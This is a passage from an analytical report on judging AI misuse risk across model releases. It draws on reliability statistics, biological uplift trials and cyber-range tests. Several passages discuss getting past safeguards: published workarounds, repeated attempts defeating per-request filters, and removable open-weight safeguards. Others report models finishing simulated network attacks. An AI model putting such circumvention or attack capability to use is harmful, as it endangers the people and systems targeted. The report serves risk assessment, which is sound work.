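Attempts may not be independent either. A hundred failures by people using the same ineffective method are closer to one failure than to a hundred as evidence, and if one person publishes a way around a model's safeguards, many others can succeed together. Software engineers face the same problem when they assess reliability. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly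 change. They find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system can have even less after a long run of successful tests, because the run has several possible explanations. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect. The bounds calculated above are therefore probably too low when attacks come in clusters.

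### Pocock's criteria for historical evidence

For half a century, medical statisticians have debated how to use old evidence. A drug trial usually compares patients who take the new drug with a control group who get a placebo or the standard treatment. Recruiting a control group is expensive, and for a rare disease it may be impossible, so researchers would like to reuse control patients from earlier trials. According to *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, this can make a trial smaller and more precise if the old outcomes agree with those of current patients, but can bias the results and produce more false positives if they don't.

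In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out conditions that old control patients should meet before anyone pools them with new ones. Records from AI models meet some of them better than others:

1. **The old and new control patients had the same treatment.** A new model fails this condition by definition. Pocock wanted to use past patients to learn about present patients on the same treatment, whereas pooling misuse records is more like using last year's drug to estimate the side effects of this year's. What attackers achieve without AI is a closer match to a control group, although search engines and other tools also change.
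2. **The old trial was recent and admitted patients by the same rules.** The matching rules for AI are the terms of access. A record from a model that only trusted users could reach doesn't meet this condition for a model on general release.
3. **Both trials measured outcomes in the same way.** Developers have changed how they look for misuse, and a company that improves its monitoring will find more misuse even if the true rate stays the same. *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* describes a similar problem in medicine, where more sensitive diagnosis changes how severe the disease is among patients at a given stage. Monitoring matters less for a mass-casualty attack, which people would notice, though they might not learn that the attacker had used AI.
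4. **The patients were similar.** For AI this means users with similar skills and motives. Attackers get better at using models over time, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the record ages.
5. **The same organisation ran both trials, with largely the same investigators.** Successive models from one company come closest, since they may share usage policies and security staff. A rival's model of the same generation may have more similar abilities but different safeguards.
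6. **There is no other reason to expect different results.** A test that shows the new model doing something dangerous that the old one couldn't do is such a reason. If the new model has improved at hacking but not at biology, the old record might meet this condition for biological attacks and fail it for cyberattacks.

Medical data sets rarely pass either. *Summarising salient information on historical controls* (Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues, 2020) says that historical data only occasionally meet Pocock's criteria exactly, and that full pooling is acceptable only if the old and new control patients come from essentially the same study. It replaces the pass-or-fail test with a set of questions about how the studies differ, then recommends a statistical method that suits the differences. Regulators are flexible too. *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making* (Jahanshahi,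 Gregg and colleagues, 2021) found 45 products that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2000 and 2019 with the help of control data from outside the trial, in the medical fields it examined. The agency is most open to such data when a disease has a predictable course, but serious AI misuse has no such predictable baseline.

Hatswell and colleagues also explain when studies are "exchangeable", meaning that researchers can treat the old studies and the new one as a random sample from the same population of studies. Successive AI models are not a random sample, because developers build each one to be better than the last. The studies may still be exchangeable once researchers account for the known differences between them. For AI, that would mean comparing models with the same dangerous capabilities, the same safeguards and similar users, whatever their release dates. This is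 a good argument for using records from the same model generation.

However, one has to know which differences matter. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy*, an early critique of historical controls, cites the statistician Marvin Schneiderman's objection that using such controls almost assumes one knows everything that determines how patients respond. Researchers studying AI misuse have the same problem, because they don't know which skill would-be attackers lack.

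### Power priors

There are many ways to give old evidence partial weight. One is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. The analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0, which discards the old data, and 1, which pools them fully with the new data. The analyst then uses the result as the starting belief, or prior, for analysing the new data.

If the old record is clean, its likelihood is exp(−λT). The method raises this to the power a, which gives exp(−λaT), so the T old years count as aT years. This is the same as dividing them by r, with a = 1/r, so a weight of 0.2 gives the same bound as a fivefold risk ratio.

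The two approaches differ once the old record contains events. Suppose the old models had two events in four years, a rate of 0.5 a year. If r is 5, the best estimate for the new model is 2.5 a year. A power prior with a weight of 0.2 treats the record as 0.4 events in 0.8 years, so the best estimate stays at 0.5 and only the uncertainty grows. A power prior is therefore suitable when the old data are less relevant but have no known bias. If the new model is probably more dangerous, one also has to raise the estimate. The power prior can't account for a safer model either, because its weight can't go above 1.

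The power prior method doesn't specify how much weight to give the old data. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) lists two usual ways to choose the weight: asking experts in advance, or measuring how far the old and new data conflict. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says the right amount of borrowing has been an open question since the method appeared. Its own rule gives fully compatible old data a weight of 1.

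Applying that advice mechanically to misuse records would be dangerous. Two clean records look compatible whether r is 1 or 100, so a method that gives more weight to data that look alike would pool them fully even though the data can't justify it. "Test then pool", another method that Hatswell and colleagues list, has the same problem, because a researcher using it pools the data unless a test finds a difference.

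Other versions of the power prior treat the weight as unknown and learn it from the data. They are more cautious, but they don't help much here. With four clean years and three clean months, an analyst who starts with no view about the rate and treats every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely would see the average weight rise only from 0.5 to 0.55. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) proves for a broad class of models that, as data accumulate, the learned weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but doesn't go to one even if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also concludes that complete discounting is possible but complete pooling is not.

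An analyst can also give each old data set its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a version in which the analyst estimates these weights together, so that each source also helps determine the others' weights. For AI, data from last year's model could get a weight of 0.5 and data from the one before it 0.25, which is what a yearly doubling of the hazard rate would imply.

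Applying a single weight to a whole record may be wrong. *LEAP* (Alt and Liu, 2023) objects to discounting all the old patients equally when only some of them resemble the new ones, and its method looks for the relevant patients. A misuse record also mixes very different people. In the earlier example of the ten-step project, a better model made a novice 110 times as likely to succeed, but an expert who needed help with only three steps was four times as likely to succeed. Clean years among experts would therefore deserve a weight of about 1/4, and clean years among novices less than 1/100. The record rarely shows how many people were novices and how many were experts.

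### Replacing software with something thought to be better

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a problem even closer to this one. A nuclear plant might replace emergency shutdown software that has run for years with new software that has only been tested. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, asked how much the old software's history can add to the case for the new software.

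One analysis of replacing an old system with a new one measures reliability as the probability that a system fails when called on to act. It assumes that the new system does the same job in the same environment, that its failures on different occasions are independent, and that it has passed all its tests. It also assumes that the assessor has some confidence c that the new system is no worse than the old one. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, considers every set of beliefs consistent with the few that the assessor can justify and reports the most pessimistic answer, so the assessor doesn't have to supply a complete set of beliefs.

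In the simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the pessimistic estimate is that the new system fails about 10% of the time. In the 90% of cases where it is no worse, it could be exactly as bad as the old one, and in the other 10% it could fail every time, which accounts for nearly all of the expected failures.

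Clean tests, meaning tests without failures, soon rule out a system that fails every time. But if the assessor knows only that the old system probably fails less than once in 1,000 demands, the pessimistic estimate of the new system's failure probability never falls below one in 1,000, however many tests it passes. A lower estimate requires evidence that the old system may be much better than that, or even free of faults. If the assessor gives a 50% chance that the old system is perfect, and is 99% confident that it meets the one-in-1,000 standard and 90% confident that the new system is no worse, 10,000 clean tests of the new system lower the estimate to about one in 27,000.

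Using the old system's record can require more testing than ignoring it if the assessor doubts that the new system is at least as reliable. In an illustrative example from Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor has a detailed distribution for the old system's reliability and 90% confidence that the new system is no worse. The assessor needs 100,000 failure-free tests to support an expected failure rate of about one in 8,800. A standard calculation that ignores the old system and asks for 99% confidence needs 40,394. If the assessor were certain that the new system is no worse, 100,000 tests would support a much stronger claim, for which the standard calculation would need about 175,000. The two methods make slightly different kinds of claim, but the old record clearly helps only if confidence that the new system is no worse is high.

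Littlewood and colleagues' most surprising result is a proof that an assessor who is certain a new system is at least as good as the old one will be too optimistic if they apply their beliefs about the old system to the new one and then update on its tests. This approach seems cautious, but if the old system was bad, the new one might be only a little better, just good enough to pass the tests for a long time, and ordinary updating gives this possibility too little weight. In one of their examples, ordinary updating after 100,000 tests without a failure gives an expected failure rate of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the conservative answer is 2.6 in 100,000. Full pooling of misuse records makes an even stronger assumption, that the old and new rates are identical.

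They add that the same mathematics applies when the system stays the same and its environment changes. Engineers reused the Ariane IV rocket's inertial platform in Ariane V, believing the new conditions were no harder on it. They were wrong, and the first Ariane V broke up in 1996. An unchanged AI model can also face a harder environment, for instance if users connect it to new tools.

### "Proven in use"

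Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extended this work to "proven in use" arguments, which hold that a system will be safe now because it has operated successfully in the past. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-critical electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and conditions are identical. Salako and colleagues think it is reasonable to call this too strict. They say small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old experience is still relevant, only a little less so.

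One example is an autonomous vehicle that has driven in City A without a fatal accident and is about to start in City B. Its maker wants to show that it is as safe in City B as an average human driver, who has about one fatal accident in 100 million miles. The maker is 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than an average human driver in each city, and 95% confident that it is no less safe in City B than in City A. The method gives the lowest confidence in the City B claim that is consistent with these beliefs.

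As clean miles in City A accumulate, this confidence in the vehicle's safety in City B rises and then falls. With no driving yet in City B, their formula gives about 89% after the first clean mile in City A, a peak of about 94% after 460 million, 86% after 10 billion and 46% after 30 billion.

The fall comes from the 5% doubt. The maker's stated beliefs allow the vehicle to be almost perfect in City A and just short of the required standard in City B. Billions of clean miles are evidence against the vehicle being merely very good in City A, but not against it being almost perfect there, so the pessimistic case makes up a growing share of the remaining probability. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object, rightly, that experience would seldom support a belief like "if A turns out to be extremely good, then B must be inadequate". They advise assessors who find that belief absurd to look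 for evidence that rules it out.

If a model must pass some capability threshold before it can help with serious harm, an old model below the threshold would have an almost perfect record because it was too weak to help anybody, and a new model could be above it. The longer and cleaner the old record, the more plausible it becomes that the old model was too weak. But a clean record is also what we would expect if few people want to do serious harm, so it isn't necessarily bad news about the new model. Telling these explanations apart requires other evidence, such as tests of what the new model can do.

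### When safeguards could restore the premise

Both reliability papers mostly consider changes that are probably improvements, such as a repaired bug or a gentler environment. A more capable AI model does more of everything its users ask, including harmful things, so for misuse the natural presumption is that the newer model is worse. An assessor could keep the method and weaken the premise from "no worse" to "at most r times worse". In the simple example above, with an old failure rate of one in 1,000 and 90% confidence, allowing the new system to be up to ten times worse raises the pessimistic estimate only from 10.1% to 10.9%. Most of that estimate still comes from the 10% doubt, which is another reason to worry less about the exact value of r than about whether anyone can rule out very large values.

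Better safeguards could make "no worse" true again. Suppose a new model makes an unblocked attempt at harm ten times as likely to succeed, while its safeguards let through 2% of attempts instead of 20%. If each attacker tries only once, the two changes cancel and r is 1. But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would get past the old safeguards 89% of the time and the new ones 18% of the time. The new safeguards are then only about five times better, and r is about 2. Safeguards that work well on single requests can therefore be much less effective against people who keep trying, unless the developer also bans their accounts.

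Salako and colleagues describe when an added protection gives strong grounds for the premise that the new system is no riskier than the old one. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, the combination fails only in situations where the old system would also have failed. The risk can then only go down, apart from the small chance that the monitor introduces a fault of its own. A developer who adds a classifier to a model already on the market is in nearly this position, so the model's old record carries over well. This reasoning doesn't hold for a developer who releases a stronger model with a better classifier, because the stronger model can fail in ways that the old model's weakness ruled out. The premise then depends on tests showing that the new safeguards reduce the risk by at least as much as the new abilities raise it.

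Salako and colleagues suggest estimating c from how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on c. There is a little evidence of this kind for AI. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested whether models would carry out innocent tasks, such as translation, on harmful material that the user supplied. Some updated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were riskier than the versions they replaced. Among three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the better a version ranked for general performance, the riskier it was. These models are old and the test covers a mild form of misuse, so the results are weak evidence about present safeguards. They do show that a newer version from the same company can be worse, even when the change is small.

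The premise has the least support for open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that their safeguards are easier to remove and that people can use the models outside any monitored environment. An assessor comparing a new open-weight model with an old one should therefore give little credit for improved safeguards, so r depends mainly on what the two models can do.

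## Uplift trials on successive models

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps the people who use it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a control group, which usually has only the internet, or a treatment group, which has the internet and an AI model. Everyone gets the same task and amount of time, and graders score the results, preferably without knowing who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups unlikely to differ much in skill at the start, so a large gap in their scores probably comes from the model.

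Trials are the most direct evidence about the risk ratio, r, because researchers know how many people tried and can see how far the unsuccessful ones got. Misuse records seldom include this information. If researchers run the same trial on an old model and a new one, they can estimate r by dividing the new success rate by the old one, as long as the number of real-world attempts stays the same.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the task resembles real misuse. Asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, so they write a plan or practise a harmless laboratory technique instead. Developers also tend to remove a model's safeguards for a trial. This gives a better measure of the model's full ability, but the real r also depends on how many attempts the safeguards stop.

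### Two null results from January 2024

The first two well-known trials, both from January 2024, found no statistically significant uplift. Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research organisation, had 36 people plan a biological attack in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. The plans had major flaws with or without a chatbot.

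OpenAI ran a larger trial with GPT-4, then about ten months old. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken some university biology, and asked them questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. The students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41 points.

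Neither trial was large enough to show that uplift was zero. RAND's volunteers used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to help, so their result reflects the safeguards as well as the models' abilities. OpenAI mostly avoided this problem by using a research version of GPT-4.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts the company's later trials with a similarly designed 2023 experiment that found no significant difference. It says the later results show clearer warning signs and attributes the change to better models. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the trials also had different volunteers, time limits and safeguards, so the difference between their results doesn't measure r.

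### Anthropic's planning trials

The closest thing to a published measurement of r for biological weapons is a planning trial of three of Anthropic's models. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists no such trial for the six other developers it covers.

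According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the control group scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times the control score, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, or 2.53 times. The older Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times. Anthropic's threshold for requiring stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or a score of 70%. Participants with Opus 4 scored below this, but the top of their range, 76%, was above it. Every participant still made critical errors.

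The three figures cover only two release dates, too few to establish an accelerating trend, because Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day in May 2025, three months after Sonnet 3.7. The gap between the two models released together was about five times as large as the gap between the two Sonnets. Anyone judging Opus 4 by Sonnet 4's record would have been relying on evidence from a noticeably weaker model, even though the two were the same age.

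Turning these scores into a risk ratio is much harder. If a score were the chance that a plan works, r between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would be 63 divided by 42, or 1.5. If it were the chance of getting each step right in a ten-step project, r would be 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If critical errors would have made every plan fail, both success rates would be zero and r would be undefined. The scores suggest that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4, but they don't show how much more likely an attack would be to succeed.

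The series of trials stops at Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, because it reserves these expensive trials for weaker models whose need for strong safeguards is in doubt.

### Trials in a laboratory

Some researchers have tested volunteers at the bench, since a good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 with eight people and fairly basic laboratory protocols, and found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, which left the model little room to help. Anthropic took the strong results as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people think.

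Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave 77 of them access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The volunteers worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Staff who scored the samples didn't know which group they came from.

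The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with a model making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the model group than in the control group. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model combining all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task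 of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval makes a very large uplift unlikely for these novices with mid-2025 models. It is good evidence for the view that those models could not turn a beginner into a virologist. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate worst-case risk, because newer models and better tools might help more. Their trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

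If a model made success on each of the three core tasks 1.42 times as likely and the gains multiplied, as in the earlier chain of steps, success on the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated that it was only 1.32 times as likely. Variation in skill, which flattens the curve, might explain the difference, but nine successes are too few to tell.

### Protocols written by non-experts

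The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a much larger effect for a written task. The institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet.

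Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as making success almost five times more likely, but 4.7 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 10% of the control group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 34% of the model group did, or 3.4 times the rate. If 50% of the control group had, it would mean 82%, or 1.6 times the rate. The confidence interval starts at 2.8, which still rules out a null result, so this is the strongest published evidence that models can help non-experts with a written task of this kind.

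This result is weaker evidence of what the same people could do in a laboratory. The institute scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing, and it tested only some of the protocols in a laboratory. It also reports that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but it gives no numbers.

### Why the results differ

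Results differ most clearly between written tasks and lab work. Volunteers in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for another task. As a result, volunteers who used them asked for materials sooner but were right about as often as the control group.

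Results also depend on how the trials are scored. The planning trials give partial credit, so a plan with fewer mistakes scores higher even if it would still fail. Hong and colleagues' main outcome gave no credit to anyone who missed a core task, but models seemed to help when they counted partial progress instead. The dispute over emergent abilities shows the same pattern. Partial scores reveal improvement earlier, although success rates measure the risk more directly.

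A trial can also miss uplift because its task is too easy, as in Anthropic's pilot, or too hard, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The evidence is mixed on whether skilled or unskilled volunteers benefit more. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more than students. Hong and colleagues point out that novices often can't tell when a model is wrong, although prior biology experience made no detectable difference among their own volunteers, who were nearly all beginners. Several experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people don't notice errors outside their own field.

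Volunteers may also be bad at using the models. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, however, people who interacted more with the model succeeded more often. Participants chose how much to use the model rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so keen volunteers might have done better anyway. A determined attacker with months to practise might get more out of a model than students with four hours of training, so these trials could underestimate uplift.

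### Trials on models from 2026

Anthropic's published human trials on several of its 2026 models all involve work on paper. The most informative is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in April 2026. Biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. Participants made an average of 4.3 such mistakes with Mythos Preview, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and, in an earlier trial, 5.6 with Opus 4.5.

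Mythos Preview seems better than both Opus models, but Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, which could easily be chance. The Mythos Preview group had 12 people and the others had 10 each, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The best protocols written with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each had two critical mistakes. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical mistakes notable.

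Small differences in these averages can imply large differences in risk. If a participant were equally likely to fail at each of the 18 points, and a mistake at one didn't affect the others, the chance of writing a protocol with no critical mistakes would be about 0.03% with Opus 4.6, 0.12% with Opus 4.5 and 0.7% with Mythos Preview. Participants using Mythos Preview would be 27 times as likely to write a sound protocol as those using Opus 4.6, but only six times as likely as those using Opus 4.5. At Anthropic's notable level the chance would be 15%, about 20 times that with Mythos Preview. These figures are only illustrations, since mistakes surely cluster in weaker participants, but they show how hard it is to estimate r from ten people per model.

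In another trial, Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. No plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and graders judged the results consistent with those of earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic ran a version of this trial for Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but again every plan had critical gaps. In a chemistry exercise, non-experts with Mythos 5 did significantly better than a control group with only the internet.

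In one exercise, six pairs used Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each pair had a biologist and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and the other three were generalists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. The work took 16 hours, and graders estimated that it would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

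In September Anthropic ran the exercise with five pairs and Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better this time, though graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Every pair had the model in both exercises, so there was no control group for measuring uplift. The results still suggest that a person who knows how to use the model can make up for much of another person's missing expertise, at least on paper. If so, trials in which novices work alone may miss an important way attackers could use these models.

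No randomised laboratory trial on a 2026 model appears to have come out by early October 2026. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore the best estimate of hands-on uplift, and it cannot yet be compared with one from a newer model.

### A slope or a jump

Anthropic's figures are the nearest thing to a series on successive models:

| Model | Release | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | Two-day plan | 1.53 times the control score |
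| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Two-day plan | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Two-day plan | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Protocol | 5.6 critical mistakes out of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Protocol | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Protocol | 4.3 |

Because the task changes halfway down, these numbers can't be used to calculate a ratio between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview. Each half has three models and about ten people per model. The results in both halves fit steady improvement plus noise, but they don't rule out a jump between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 or between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Biologists who tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or worse.

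In these trials, no model has yet taken a group from flawed plans to plans without critical errors. If a capability threshold for complete, workable plans exists, Anthropic's participants had not crossed it by June 2026 in the scenarios it tested. But complete successes can still become common quite suddenly while the average falls smoothly, as the 18-point example illustrates.

Trials of a realistic size are much better at detecting a large rise in success between models than a gradual one. If 6% of people succeed with an old model and 9% with a new one, researchers would need about 1,200 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 16 times the size of each group in Hong and colleagues' trial. If the new model instead raised success to 30%, about 40 people per model would be enough. Repeating a trial of Hong and colleagues' size on each new generation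 would therefore probably detect a fivefold rise in hands-on success but miss modest rises that add up over several generations.

The results of uplift trials on successive models would be comparable only if the control group had the same tools each time. Anthropic keeps its baseline fixed by comparing its models with the tools available in 2023.

### How long the results take

Hong and colleagues' volunteers started work on June 26, 2025, a month after Opus 4 came out. They gained access to GPT-5 in the sixth week and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper appeared on February 18, 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4 and six months after the last session. By then Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.6. If the hazard rate doubled every four months, as in one of the earlier illustrations, it would have grown almost fivefold in those nine months, or about 1.7-fold if it doubled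 every year.

Some of this delay is hard to avoid because cells take time to grow and beginners need weeks to learn the lab work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab, says that such studies can take months to plan and run.

Written trials can be finished before a model's release. Anthropic's take two to four days and use an early version of the model, so the results can be published on release day. Developers can therefore get evidence about planning quickly, but evidence about laboratory work, where uplift is most disputed, comes later. Even written trials may not keep up with new models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model is unlikely to replace the rare experts needed for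 a novel weapon. But it notes that this judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and warns that slow human evaluations may become impractical or outdated as models improve.

A null result goes out of date faster than a positive one. If a model helps novices a great deal in a trial, a more capable model without safeguards will probably help them at least as much, so the finding remains a reason for caution. But after a trial finds no uplift, the next model may be the first to provide some. RAND's and OpenAI's null results are fair evidence about the chatbots of 2023, and Hong and colleagues' result about those of mid-2025. Applying any of them to a model released in late 2026 would require evidence from other tests that the new model is no better at the same work.

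## Capability and safeguard tests across model releases

Testers can give the same tasks to every new AI model without recruiting volunteers, and they often get access before launch. Capability tests measure what a model can do by itself, usually with its safeguards switched off. Safeguard tests measure how often someone can get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. Repeating both kinds of test across releases gives the best available evidence on whether the risk ratio between two models is close to 1 or much larger.

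### A steady index and an abrupt attack

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose by about 15 points a year in data up to December 2025 and about 14 points a year in data up to September 2026. Someone following the index could have forecast the next leading score fairly well.

Results varied much more on a simulated cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built an imitation company network in which a complete attack has 32 steps and takes a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI tested a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview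 (a version saved further into its development), which finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The average number of steps rose by 38% between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, while complete attacks went from none to three in ten. This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier example of the ten-step project. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later checkpoint was better, since two equally good versions could easily finish three times and six times. But the later one also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a notable jump doesn't always need a new release. A misuse record filed under one model's name may therefore cover two quite different levels of ability.

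In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI also combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If the hazard rate doubled every four months, a model seven months ahead would be 3.4 times as dangerous as the trend implied, with an interval of 1.7 to 9.5 times.

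The leap was mostly in writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, received findings from Mythos Preview that contained one new low-severity flaw and four false alarms. An attacker needs both skills, and r between the same two models may be large for one skill and close to 1 for the other.

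Epoch AI was partly answering sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests, and that GPT-5.5's launch hadn't led to a cyber catastrophe. Inferring from one model to another is usually safest when both are of the same generation, but Epoch AI replied that these two were not really of the same generation. Some comparisons had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, where a large difference in ability hardly shows.

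### From never to always

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a harder simulation. The Zero Energy network has stronger defences than the 32-step one and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

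Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for cyber abilities, had compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in September, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On most of its tests the gap was much smaller:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (complete attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
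| AISI, Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

Judged by the medium challenges alone, success doubled between the two models. Zero Energy alone would suggest that a capability threshold lay between them, and the elite challenges alone would suggest no progress. Whether progress looks smooth depends heavily on how hard the test is for the models being compared. Real targets also vary in difficulty, so a new model probably brings a modest gain against weakly defended networks and a sudden one against some better defended ones.

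GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra tie on Zero Energy, but the newer model is cheaper to use. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, with median times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

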